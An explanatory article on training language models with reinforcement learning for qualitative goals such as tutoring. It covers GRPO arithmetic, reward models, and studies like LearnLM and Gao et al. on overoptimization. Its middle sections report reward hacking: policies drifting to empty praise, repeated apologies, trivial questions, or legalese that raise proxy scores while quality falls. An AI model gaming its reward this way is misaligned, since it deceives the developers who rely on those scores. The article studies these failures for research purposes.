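# Reinforcement learning for qualitative goals in language models, with good teaching as the main case

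## What a qualitative goal is, and how reinforcement learning uses a score

In reinforcement learning, a computer program makes an attempt, something outside the program gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure changes the program so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after the model has learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. The method works very well where the score is easy to get, as with a sum that has one right answer. Much of what people want from a chatbot is harder to score. Goals of this kind, such as sound teaching, good prose and careful medical advice, are called qualitative goals. Teaching is the most useful of them to study, because a later test can measure what the student can do alone.

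A student has to solve 3(x + 4) = 21. She multiplies the x by 3 but forgets the 4, so she writes 3x + 4 = 21, which gives x = 17/3. One tutor replies that the 3 has to multiply both terms, so the equation becomes 3x + 12 = 21, 3x is 9 and x is 3. Another tutor replies, "Put x = 1 into 3(x + 4), then into 3x + 4. Do you get the same number?" She would get 15 and 7. Which reply deserves the higher score?

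A program that searches for the right answer gives the worked solution 1 and the guiding question 0, because only the worked solution contains x = 3. Many teachers would reverse those scores, though probably not for every student. A student who first saw brackets that morning may not know what to make of 15 and 7, while one who made a single slip in a page of correct work may need only "check the bracket".

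### Where the score comes from

The language model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule for choosing what to output given what came before. The score is called the reward, and it can apply to one reply or to a whole conversation. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs and their failures, Verma (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation, where a model copies demonstrations and can at best match the demonstrator. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can find a move that no demonstration contains and keep using it if it raises the reward.

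The result of training therefore depends heavily on the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running tests on code. Without such a check, developers often train a reward model. People compare outputs and pick the one they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score. Training a policy on preferences collected this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other common method uses a judge, a language model instructed to score another model's outputs, often against a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria).

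*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed check with judges. The policy is a small language model that tutors a simulated student, also a language model, in maths. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and a program compares its answers with the known solution. Judges read the whole conversation and accept or reject it based on whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether its help was useful.

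All of these numbers are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality that people want. The fixed check is a proxy too, because it shows only that the student model produced the right number with the tutor's words still in its input, while a teacher wants a person to be able to solve the next problem without help. Training that raises the proxy but leaves the quality unchanged or worse is usually called reward hacking. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

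### One training step, with numbers

A raw score says little by itself. A reward of 0.7 might be a triumph on a hard problem or a fumble on an easy one, so the training procedure needs something to compare it with. Older methods train a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and used the policy's other attempts at the same prompt as the comparison. This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its central quantity is the advantage:

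advantage of a reply = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the prompt is the student's faulty line, 3x + 4 = 21, and the policy writes eight replies. A judge gives 1 to any reply it accepts as good teaching and 0 to the rest. Seven replies solve the equation for the student and get 0, while the eighth asks her to try x = 1 and gets 1.

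The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, so the accepted reply is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. The squares of these eight differences add up to 0.875. Dividing that sum by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.354. Each reply's advantage is its difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, which is about 2.47 for the accepted reply and about −0.35 for each rejected one.

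The procedure now adjusts the policy to make every token (a word or piece of a word) of the guiding question more probable in that situation, and every token of the seven worked solutions slightly less probable. A cap limits how much one step can change a token's probability, typically to about 20%. Then the altered policy writes new replies and the cycle repeats. Later, when the judge accepts six of eight replies, the same arithmetic gives an accepted reply only 0.54.

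| Replies accepted | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a hard push, and the push weakens as the behaviour becomes ordinary. By six of eight, the large number belongs to the failures. (The figures assume division by 7 instead of 8, the "sample" standard deviation, which is the default in PyTorch, a software library widely used for such training. Dividing by 8 gives 2.65 and −0.38 for the single success, and nothing here turns on the difference.)

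Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update from one prompt scales exactly with the group's standard deviation. The update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split, and zero when every reply gets the same score, as in the top and bottom rows of the table. If a policy asks a useful question once in twenty replies, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain no such question, and the model can't learn to ask one from those groups. Verma saw the reward stay at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never succeeded at the task. Reinforcement learning amplifies good teaching that a model already produces occasionally, but if the model never produces any, developers first have to train it on examples.

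Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores, which is a problem for qualitative goals. Suppose a judge marks eight replies on a scale from 0 to 1, giving seven of them 0.70 and one 0.71. The advantages are again 2.47 and −0.35, ignoring the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. When the task is a sum, a gap of 1 separates a wrong answer from a right one. But a hundredth of a point in a judge's opinion of teaching could be noise or a slight preference for longer replies, and the formula gives it the same weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division for a different reason: it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes a setting that turns the division off. The advantages in the example then shrink to about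 0.009 and −0.001, which seems more appropriate for such a small difference.

A score is even less specific when it covers a whole conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues simulate eight complete dialogues for each problem and give each dialogue a single score, which applies equally to everything the tutor said in it. Training therefore encourages or discourages a sharp question early in the dialogue and a clumsy remark near the end together, and their effects can be separated only over many dialogues.

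### What teachers mean by sound teaching

Whether the judge should have preferred the guiding question depends on what good teaching is, not on this arithmetic. Learning scientists have long argued about that, and in 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem the assistance dilemma. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) explains that a student struggles with too little help but learns nothing with too much, because the tutor did the work. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the learning-research centre LearnLab, calls the problem central to the "education wars" between advocates of direct instruction and of discovery. It predicts that neither side will prove simply right. The best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows.

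VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children gained most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give the child just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". In 2001, Chi and colleagues found that college students learning about the heart did better on a later test the more they took part in the dialogue with their tutor. This is a correlation, and more able students may talk more.

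Work on AI tutors uses several terms from this literature. Scaffolding is support, such as questions, hints and nudges, that keeps the student working on the problem. Productive struggle is effort at a problem that is hard for the student but within reach, and a tutor who steps in too early cuts it short. Both concepts rest on the idea that people learn more from what they generate than from what they receive. The ICAP framework, which Macina and colleagues draw on, ranks engagement from passive through active and constructive to interactive, with learning expected to increase in that order. Reading the worked solution to 3(x + 4) = 21 is passive. Evaluating 3(x + 4) and 3x + 4 at x = 1, noticing that the results (15 and 7) differ, and explaining why is constructive. Pedagogical soundness is how well a tutor's conduct helps the student learn, as opposed to getting the current problem solved.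 The most obvious breach of it is answer leakage, where the tutor gives away the solution or leaves only a trivial step.

Telling is still sometimes the right thing to do. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's tutor LearnLM-Tutor, lists principles drawn from conversations with educators, including to avoid giving away solutions prematurely and to explain step by step. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as premature. A judge that scores tutors has to decide when it is time to give the solution, and the transcript may not contain enough information to do so.

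### Why chat models answer by default

General-purpose chat models tend to resolve the dilemma by giving the student the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had such models act as tutors and used another model to count how often they gave away the solution. GPT-4o gave it away in 35.2% of conversations. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 29.3% and the 72-billion-parameter model in 61.0%, so the stronger problem-solver gave away the solution more often. These models are from 2024, and the exact rates are now out of date.

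Macina and colleagues give two reasons for the habit. First, the text models first learn from leans heavily towards questions followed by their answers. Second, records of an expert holding back an answer while a novice works are scarce by comparison. In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with serious limitations.

The other reason is preference training. RLHF usually scores one reply at a time. Someone comparing the two replies to the algebra student sees a complete, correct solution next to a question that hasn't helped her yet. The question helps two turns later, when she spots the missing 3, but by then the rater has already scored the reply. Withholding the answer therefore looks unhelpful, and training makes the model do it less often.

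This second explanation has some experimental support from outside teaching. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) replaced the score for the immediate reply with an estimate of how the conversation would go afterwards, made by simulating the next few turns. On a document-editing task, models trained with this forward-looking reward produced better documents and engaged the user more actively than models trained on immediate rewards. In a trial with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. This is decent evidence that rewarding only the immediate reply makes models passive. But the people in that trial wanted a finished document, and the results don't show whether a forward-looking reward would help anyone learn more.

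One alternative to training is to instruct the model to hold back. Wu and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged questions, which brought modest gains, but the model sometimes asked for clarification when there was nothing to clarify. Jurenka and colleagues found that prompts worked for simple aspects of teaching, such as matching vocabulary to a pupil's grade, but most pedagogy was too nuanced to write down as instructions, and the results were inconsistent. They therefore turned to training, which again requires a way to score the model's responses.

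### What makes a goal qualitative

The most obvious difference between teaching and a sum is that teaching has no fixed check. No program can take the question about x = 1 and return "correct". Developers also can't write such a program by looking up what good teaching consists of. Jurenka and colleagues cite a review that found thirty independent principles in nine primary sources on instruction, and they describe much of the underlying research as small-scale and limited to narrow settings.

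What counts as good also depends on the context. A reply that is right for a student who made a careless mistake can be wrong for one who first saw brackets that morning. Subject, difficulty and prior knowledge all matter, and so do choices such as how to space practice or how many worked examples to give per question. There are too many combinations to test them all. A scorer that sees the reply but has little information about the student must partly guess how good the reply is.

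The goal also contains several qualities, and they conflict. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with no penalty for bad pedagogy, the student model's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points and the tutor leaked the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a heavy penalty, the rise was 21.2 points and the leak rate was 5.4%. Someone has to decide how much success on the immediate problem to give up so that the tutor leaks fewer solutions, because neither setting is correct in the way that an answer to an equation is. The training procedure then optimizes for that trade-off, whether or not it is a good one.

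Finally, the effect may appear only after the score has been given. Good tutors fade their support, gradually withdrawing help and setting independent work, because the student will eventually have to manage without them. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on conversations about a single problem each, and rewarded it for how well the student model did on a similar problem immediately afterwards. During training, the tutor largely stopped fading its support, since fading had no benefit within a single conversation.

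## Why a score for quality can rise while quality falls

Sceptics of this kind of training would not be surprised that the tutor stopped fading its support. They argue that any fixed score for something like teaching overrates some replies, and that training makes high-scoring replies more common whether or not they deserve their scores. They conclude that overrated replies make up a growing share of the policy's output as training continues.

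### Quality plus error

Write the score of a reply as

score = quality + error

Developers see only a total score, which is the sum of quality and error. Quality is the score an ideal assessor would give. Error is everything else, such as noise, a judge's bias towards long replies, or the effect of a gap in the rubric.

Start with a gentle case. Quality and error each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with equal spread, and neither depends on the other. A reply scores 3 above average. Nothing marks quality rather than error as the source of those 3 points, so on average each supplies half, and the reply's expected quality is only 1.5 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule:

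expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Variance is the standard deviation squared. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the quality, its variance is four times as large, and the expected quality at a score of 3 is 0.6.

Equal spread is not a harsh assumption. In this model it describes a scorer that picks the better of two random replies 75% of the time. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual ceiling for reward models at 60–75% agreement with human preferences that the models had not seen. At 60%, a score of 3 is worth about 0.3. (Some of that disagreement probably comes from inconsistent raters, so the true figures may be kinder.)

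When quality and noise are equally spread, quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. The best-scoring of eight replies is on average about 2.0 above the mean in score and 1.0 above it in quality. For the best of a thousand, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Well-behaved noise therefore makes the score exaggerate progress but can't make quality fall. The sceptics' claim that quality can fall as the score rises depends on a worse kind of error.

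### Errors with heavy tails

A judge might score almost every reply sensibly but give an absurdly high score to one that contains an odd phrase. Its errors could then be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

Suppose quality still follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A reply that scores 10 could be an average reply with an error of 10, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. It could also combine a quality of 5 (about 3 in 10 million) with an error of 5 (1 in 125), which has a chance of roughly 2 in a billion. Nearly every reply that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary reply with a large error. If the error followed the same bell curve as quality, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 would be about ten billion times likelier than an average reply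 with an error of 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the expected quality of replies above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. The gain disappears completely. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

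Developers' standard way to limit this is to subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. This penalty fails when the error has heavy tails. With the 1/x³ error, a policy could leave 9,999 replies in 10,000 as they were and replace the other with one that scores over 100,000. The average reward would rise by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.002, but students would be no better taught.

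There are reasons to doubt that training often looks like this. Many judges' scores can only run from 0 to 1, and a score with those limits has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on random text, a chat model's replies and strings optimized to score highly. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the best-scoring strings were so improbable that a policy would incur a large KL penalty for using them. They prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit.

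But independence is a strong assumption. Their own counterexample is a scorer that marks excellent and terrible replies exactly right and mediocre ones erratically. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre replies that it happens to overrate, so the gain in quality vanishes again. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising with the score, however the two are correlated. In a heavy-tailed example where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst replies, expected quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

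### A score that helps first and harms later

A score can also look trustworthy on ordinary replies and fail only once training has changed which replies are ordinary. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which could stand for three things a tutor might write:

- a guiding question: quality 0.9, score 0.62, 49% of replies at the start
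- a worked solution: quality 0.6, score 0.48, 49% of replies
- warm praise with no content: quality 0.4, score 0.64, 2% of replies

The score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, perhaps warmth. It rises with quality across the untrained tutor's replies.

The policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: multiply each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. Here λ is the weight on the KL penalty, and a smaller λ means harder optimization. Applied to the three replies, the formula gives:

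| λ | Share of empty praise | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The score rises in every row. At first, almost all the change is from worked solutions to guiding questions, which the score correctly ranks higher. Once the worked solutions are gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace guiding questions with praise.

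*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologizing to get the extra reward until training collapsed.

### How hard it is to write a score without this flaw

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

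Their example is a cleaning robot with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much. Even a proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is hackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, since cleaning the first two rooms then scores higher than cleaning the third alone but is worth less.

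That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model samples its outputs from probabilities that training can adjust by any amount. The result is much stricter for policies like these. Unless one of the two rewards is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order.

The simplest version of the proof mixes the best policy with the worst, using the best one some percentage of the time. Any other policy matches one such mixture in true reward and one in proxy reward. Suppose a policy matches the 60% mixture in true reward and the 70% mixture in proxy reward. The 65% mixture then has a higher true reward than this policy but a lower proxy reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This can be avoided only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means both rewards rank the policies identically.

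Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the choice is restricted to a finite list of policies, but ordinary training doesn't choose from a list. They also show that considering only policies that already do well by the proxy doesn't help. For a tutor, an unhackable score would have to rank every possible blend of questions, hints and explanations in exactly the order that true teaching quality does, and nobody has such a score or is likely to.

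### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the experimenters trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the small models and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

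picking the best of n replies: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality first rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's failures reduce it. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. The experimenters chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit the data at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality for a given amount of drift.

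The models were from the GPT-3 era, and the gold standard was itself a reward model. The experiment therefore measures how far the proxy differs from its labels, but not how far those labels differ from what people need. For teaching, the second difference may well be larger.

Later work has confirmed the general pattern and complicated its shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as

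√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments very well, but plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact curve. They also selected and reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy.

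Fresh human feedback helps, but each additional round helps less. Gao and colleagues give a formula in which splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds a gain proportional to log k. Going from two rounds to four therefore helps only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows the decline but yields less each time.

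Quality may not rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on drift would have prevented the fall. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legalese.

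Other errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks all replies correctly if it adds the same constant to every score. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Mistakes among the best replies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that the effect of a proxy's mistakes depends mainly on where they lie in the range of scores, because training weights each reply by e^(score/λ). If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, replies from the top tenth of scores make up 63% of the output after training, and replies from the bottom half less than 1%. Confusing a bad reply with a terrible one therefore has almost no effect on quality. If the proxy reverses the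 order of the best replies, quality collapses as optimization gets stronger, but a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible result.

The best answers are also the hardest to score. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then checked whether the rubric scores picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 acting as judge. The rubric scores matched the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counting as wrong. When they showed a model pairs of excellent answers and asked it to add criteria that separated them, agreement on the strong pairs rose to 47.9%. On medical prompts, the policy trained with these improved rubrics beat a fixed competitor 34.4% of the time, up from 21.7%. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, and the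 improved rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, although scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also rose. Another version of the rubrics agreed with the judge slightly more often on strong pairs (49.2%) but produced a slightly weaker policy, so accuracy on those pairs doesn't fully determine how good the policy will be.

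Training a model to tutor runs into the same difficulty. At first the reward has the easy task of distinguishing guiding questions from replies that give away the answer, such as "x = 3". The task gets harder later, when nearly every reply is a guiding question and the reward has to distinguish excellent ones from decent ones.

### One score for twenty turns

Credit assignment means working out which turns earned a conversation its single overall score. Suppose a tutoring session has twenty turns that contribute equally and independently to the variation in its final score, so each accounts for 5% of that variation. If a sharp question at turn seven raises the score by one standard deviation of a single turn's contribution, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 150 sessions with the question and 150 without it.

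Scoring every turn is the obvious remedy, and such scores are easier to learn from, but each is another proxy the tutor can exploit. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tutoring, describes systems that rate the teaching in each reply or predict whether the student's next answer will be correct. A tutor rewarded for correct next answers can ask the algebra student, "What is 3 × 4?" The turn scores well when she answers 12, even though she still doesn't know what the bracket does. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar failure in reasoning tasks, where policies earned near-perfect step scores while their accuracy stagnated.

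As a compromise, developers can credit each turn with its simulated effect on the outcome, similar to CollabLLM's forward-looking reward. This ties the reward to the final result, but the estimate is noisy and only as good as the simulated student. Adak and colleagues conclude that the trade-off remains whichever method developers choose.

### Where the argument stops

Much of the sceptics' mathematics concerns what could happen under strong optimization. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training never goes near either of them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers had so far usually avoided hacking by taking some care.

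Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the decline occurs in small artificial environments such as grid mazes. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. This figure is weak evidence of how often the decline occurs in language models.

A policy can also decline from its peak and still be better than when it started. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward ends up below that of the starting policy. In the three-reply example, the tutor at λ = 0.01 is not hacking by this standard, because its quality has fallen from the peak to 0.784 but is still above the original 0.743. At λ = 0.005 the tutor is hacking, because its quality is below the original.

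The amount of optimization therefore matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an idealized agent, that maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe if the agent is sufficiently capable, unless the proxy carries an extremely large amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that even a crude proxy can produce an improvement if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A better proxy allows more optimization before quality declines, as the improved medical rubrics did. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues got the best training results in 13 of 15 settings by repairing rubrics against deliberate attacks before training.

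Stopping training early also works, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping rule avoids the decline in their setting. In practice, developers need a measure of quality outside the reward to know when to stop, because the reward rises both before and after quality peaks. The legal run used questions with known answers for this. For a tutor, the equivalent is a test that students take alone, given repeatedly during training.

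## The case for rewarding what expert teachers prefer

Schools usually judge a teacher by having a more experienced one watch a lesson. Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's Gemini models for education, builds its reward on a similar idea. *LearnLM* (2024) argues that nobody can define an AI tutor's ideal behaviour once and for all, so teachers or developers should state what they want the tutor to do and people should judge how well it does it.

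The team came to this view after its first tutor, LearnLM-Tutor, drew requests from schools, companies and government agencies. The team read their submissions, held more than 20 follow-up interviews, and found that appropriate behaviour for a tutor varied with age group, subject, language, culture and product. The people building tutors most often asked for a model that would reliably follow their instructions, even when a student tried to persuade it not to.

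The teacher of the student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21 might instruct the tutor, "Never state the answer. Ask one short question at a time." Another teacher, whose class first saw brackets that morning, might write, "Show one complete worked example, then set a similar problem." The question about x = 1 follows the first instruction and breaks the second. Given a teacher's instruction, a rater only has to decide which reply follows it, not whether guiding questions are better than worked solutions in general. That judgement is probably easier, and it needs less guesswork about the student.

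### From an instruction to a reward

The teacher or developer puts their wishes in a system instruction, which the model receives before the conversation starts and which takes priority over anything the student types. Some are hard constraints, such as not revealing the answer. Others are soft, such as using a motivating tone, and no simple program can check those.

The team first rewrote its demonstration conversations so that each opens with a different instruction describing the teaching that follows. The instructions have to be specific, because vague ones don't help predict the tutor's next words and the model learns to ignore them.

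Next, the team started new conversations, again with a different teaching instruction at the head of each, and had the model write replies. Raters labelled the replies by how closely they followed the instruction, and the team trained a reward model on those labels. *LearnLM* doesn't give the formula for this step, but the standard one compares two replies at a time:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

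Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, given the instruction and the conversation so far. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability that a rater would prefer the first reply. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss small, so that it gives high probability to the choices raters made.

Suppose the instruction forbids stating the answer and the raters prefer the guiding question, but the untrained reward model scores it 0.4 and the worked solution 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the raters' choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the guiding question's score and lowers the worked solution's. If the two scores end up swapped, the probability rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37.

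This formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, which reflects how much the raters agree. If they prefer one reply three times out of four, the loss is smallest when the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If they all prefer one reply, even if only very slightly, training keeps widening the gap. If they split evenly, the two replies get the same score, even when their effects on a student are very different. The size of the reward is therefore not directly connected to how much anyone learns.

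Reinforcement learning comes third, with the reward model scoring the policy's replies to a fresh set of prompts.

The team mixed its data into the same three stages of Gemini's general training, rather than applying those stages to a finished model. Tutoring data rewards holding back an answer, so it would normally clash with ordinary chatbot data, which rewards giving it. The instruction at the start of each conversation removes most of the clash by specifying which behaviour is wanted. Mixing the data keeps the model from losing other abilities, such as reasoning and safety, and the team doesn't have to retrain a separate tutor each time Gemini improves.

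The team found that demonstrations alone helped the model follow teaching instructions "somewhat", and that reinforcement learning was "significantly more effective". They attribute this to preference judgements, which often contain subtle distinctions in how a model interprets an instruction and keeps to it over a long conversation. That seems plausible, because a demonstration shows a good reply but not a near miss, such as one where the model asks the student a question and then answers it in the next sentence. The team published no figures for this comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

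### What the experts preferred

In late 2024, the team tested LearnLM against three leading models, all since replaced. It wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a type of learner, a plan for the conversation and an instruction for the tutor. In one, a programming student pastes in code that miscounts vowels and wants a quick fix, but the tutor has been told not to give the solution. People with tutoring experience played the student with LearnLM and one of the other models in turn, without being told which was which. Other experts then read both transcripts, rated each tutor and compared the two.

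This produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. *LearnLM* gives 186 role-players and 248 reviewers in its overview, but 168 and 228 in its detailed descriptions. The 186 may be 168 with two digits swapped. The 2,360 conversations make 1,180 pairs, and three reviewers per pair filling in three questionnaires each would give 10,620 assessments, which is roughly consistent with the reported total.

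The reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These percentages are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not shares of comparisons won. Assuming 100% means that every reviewer called LearnLM "much better", 31% is nearly one step from the midpoint, or about "slightly better", while 11% and 13% are each a little over a third of a step. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM started from that model, but it measures the combined effect of the demonstrations and the preference training, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

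In May 2025 the team ran a larger contest, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). By then the team had built its teaching data into Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the contest, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups between pairs of models, and 206 experts judged them. Leaving out ties, the experts thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor in 71.3% of its match-ups with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% with OpenAI's o3, 81.8% with GPT-4o and 61.0% with ChatGPT-4o, a separate version of GPT-4o.

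Both contests were blind, which is a strength. But Google wrote the scenarios and the questionnaires, and LearnLM had been trained for the same skill that the scenarios tested. The team also still had to define good teaching to some extent, because its reviewers rated every tutor on 29 general statements, including that it avoids repeating information unnecessarily. In one medical scenario, the tutor was told to reinforce learning through repetition "even if it feels redundant". A reviewer could reasonably give a tutor credit for following that instruction and still rate its teaching lower because of the repetition.

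The people who played students were much less impressed than the people who read the transcripts:

| Comparison | People playing the student | Experts reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and GPT-4o, 2024 | preferred LearnLM | preferred LearnLM (+31%) |
| LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | no substantial preference | preferred LearnLM (+11%) |
| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | no substantial preference | preferred LearnLM (+13%) |
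| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, medical subjects | no decisive preference | preferred LearnLM (+6.1% on pedagogy) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, 2025 | tied on reaching the learning goal | preferred Gemini (61.0% on better tutoring) |

The medical row comes from a small study in which 18 medical students talked to the tutors and nine physician educators read the conversations. In the other rows, both groups were educators, so expertise alone can't explain the difference. One educator who had played a student with ChatGPT-4o as the tutor said a lazy student would have loved it, but that as a tutor it was "not good at all".

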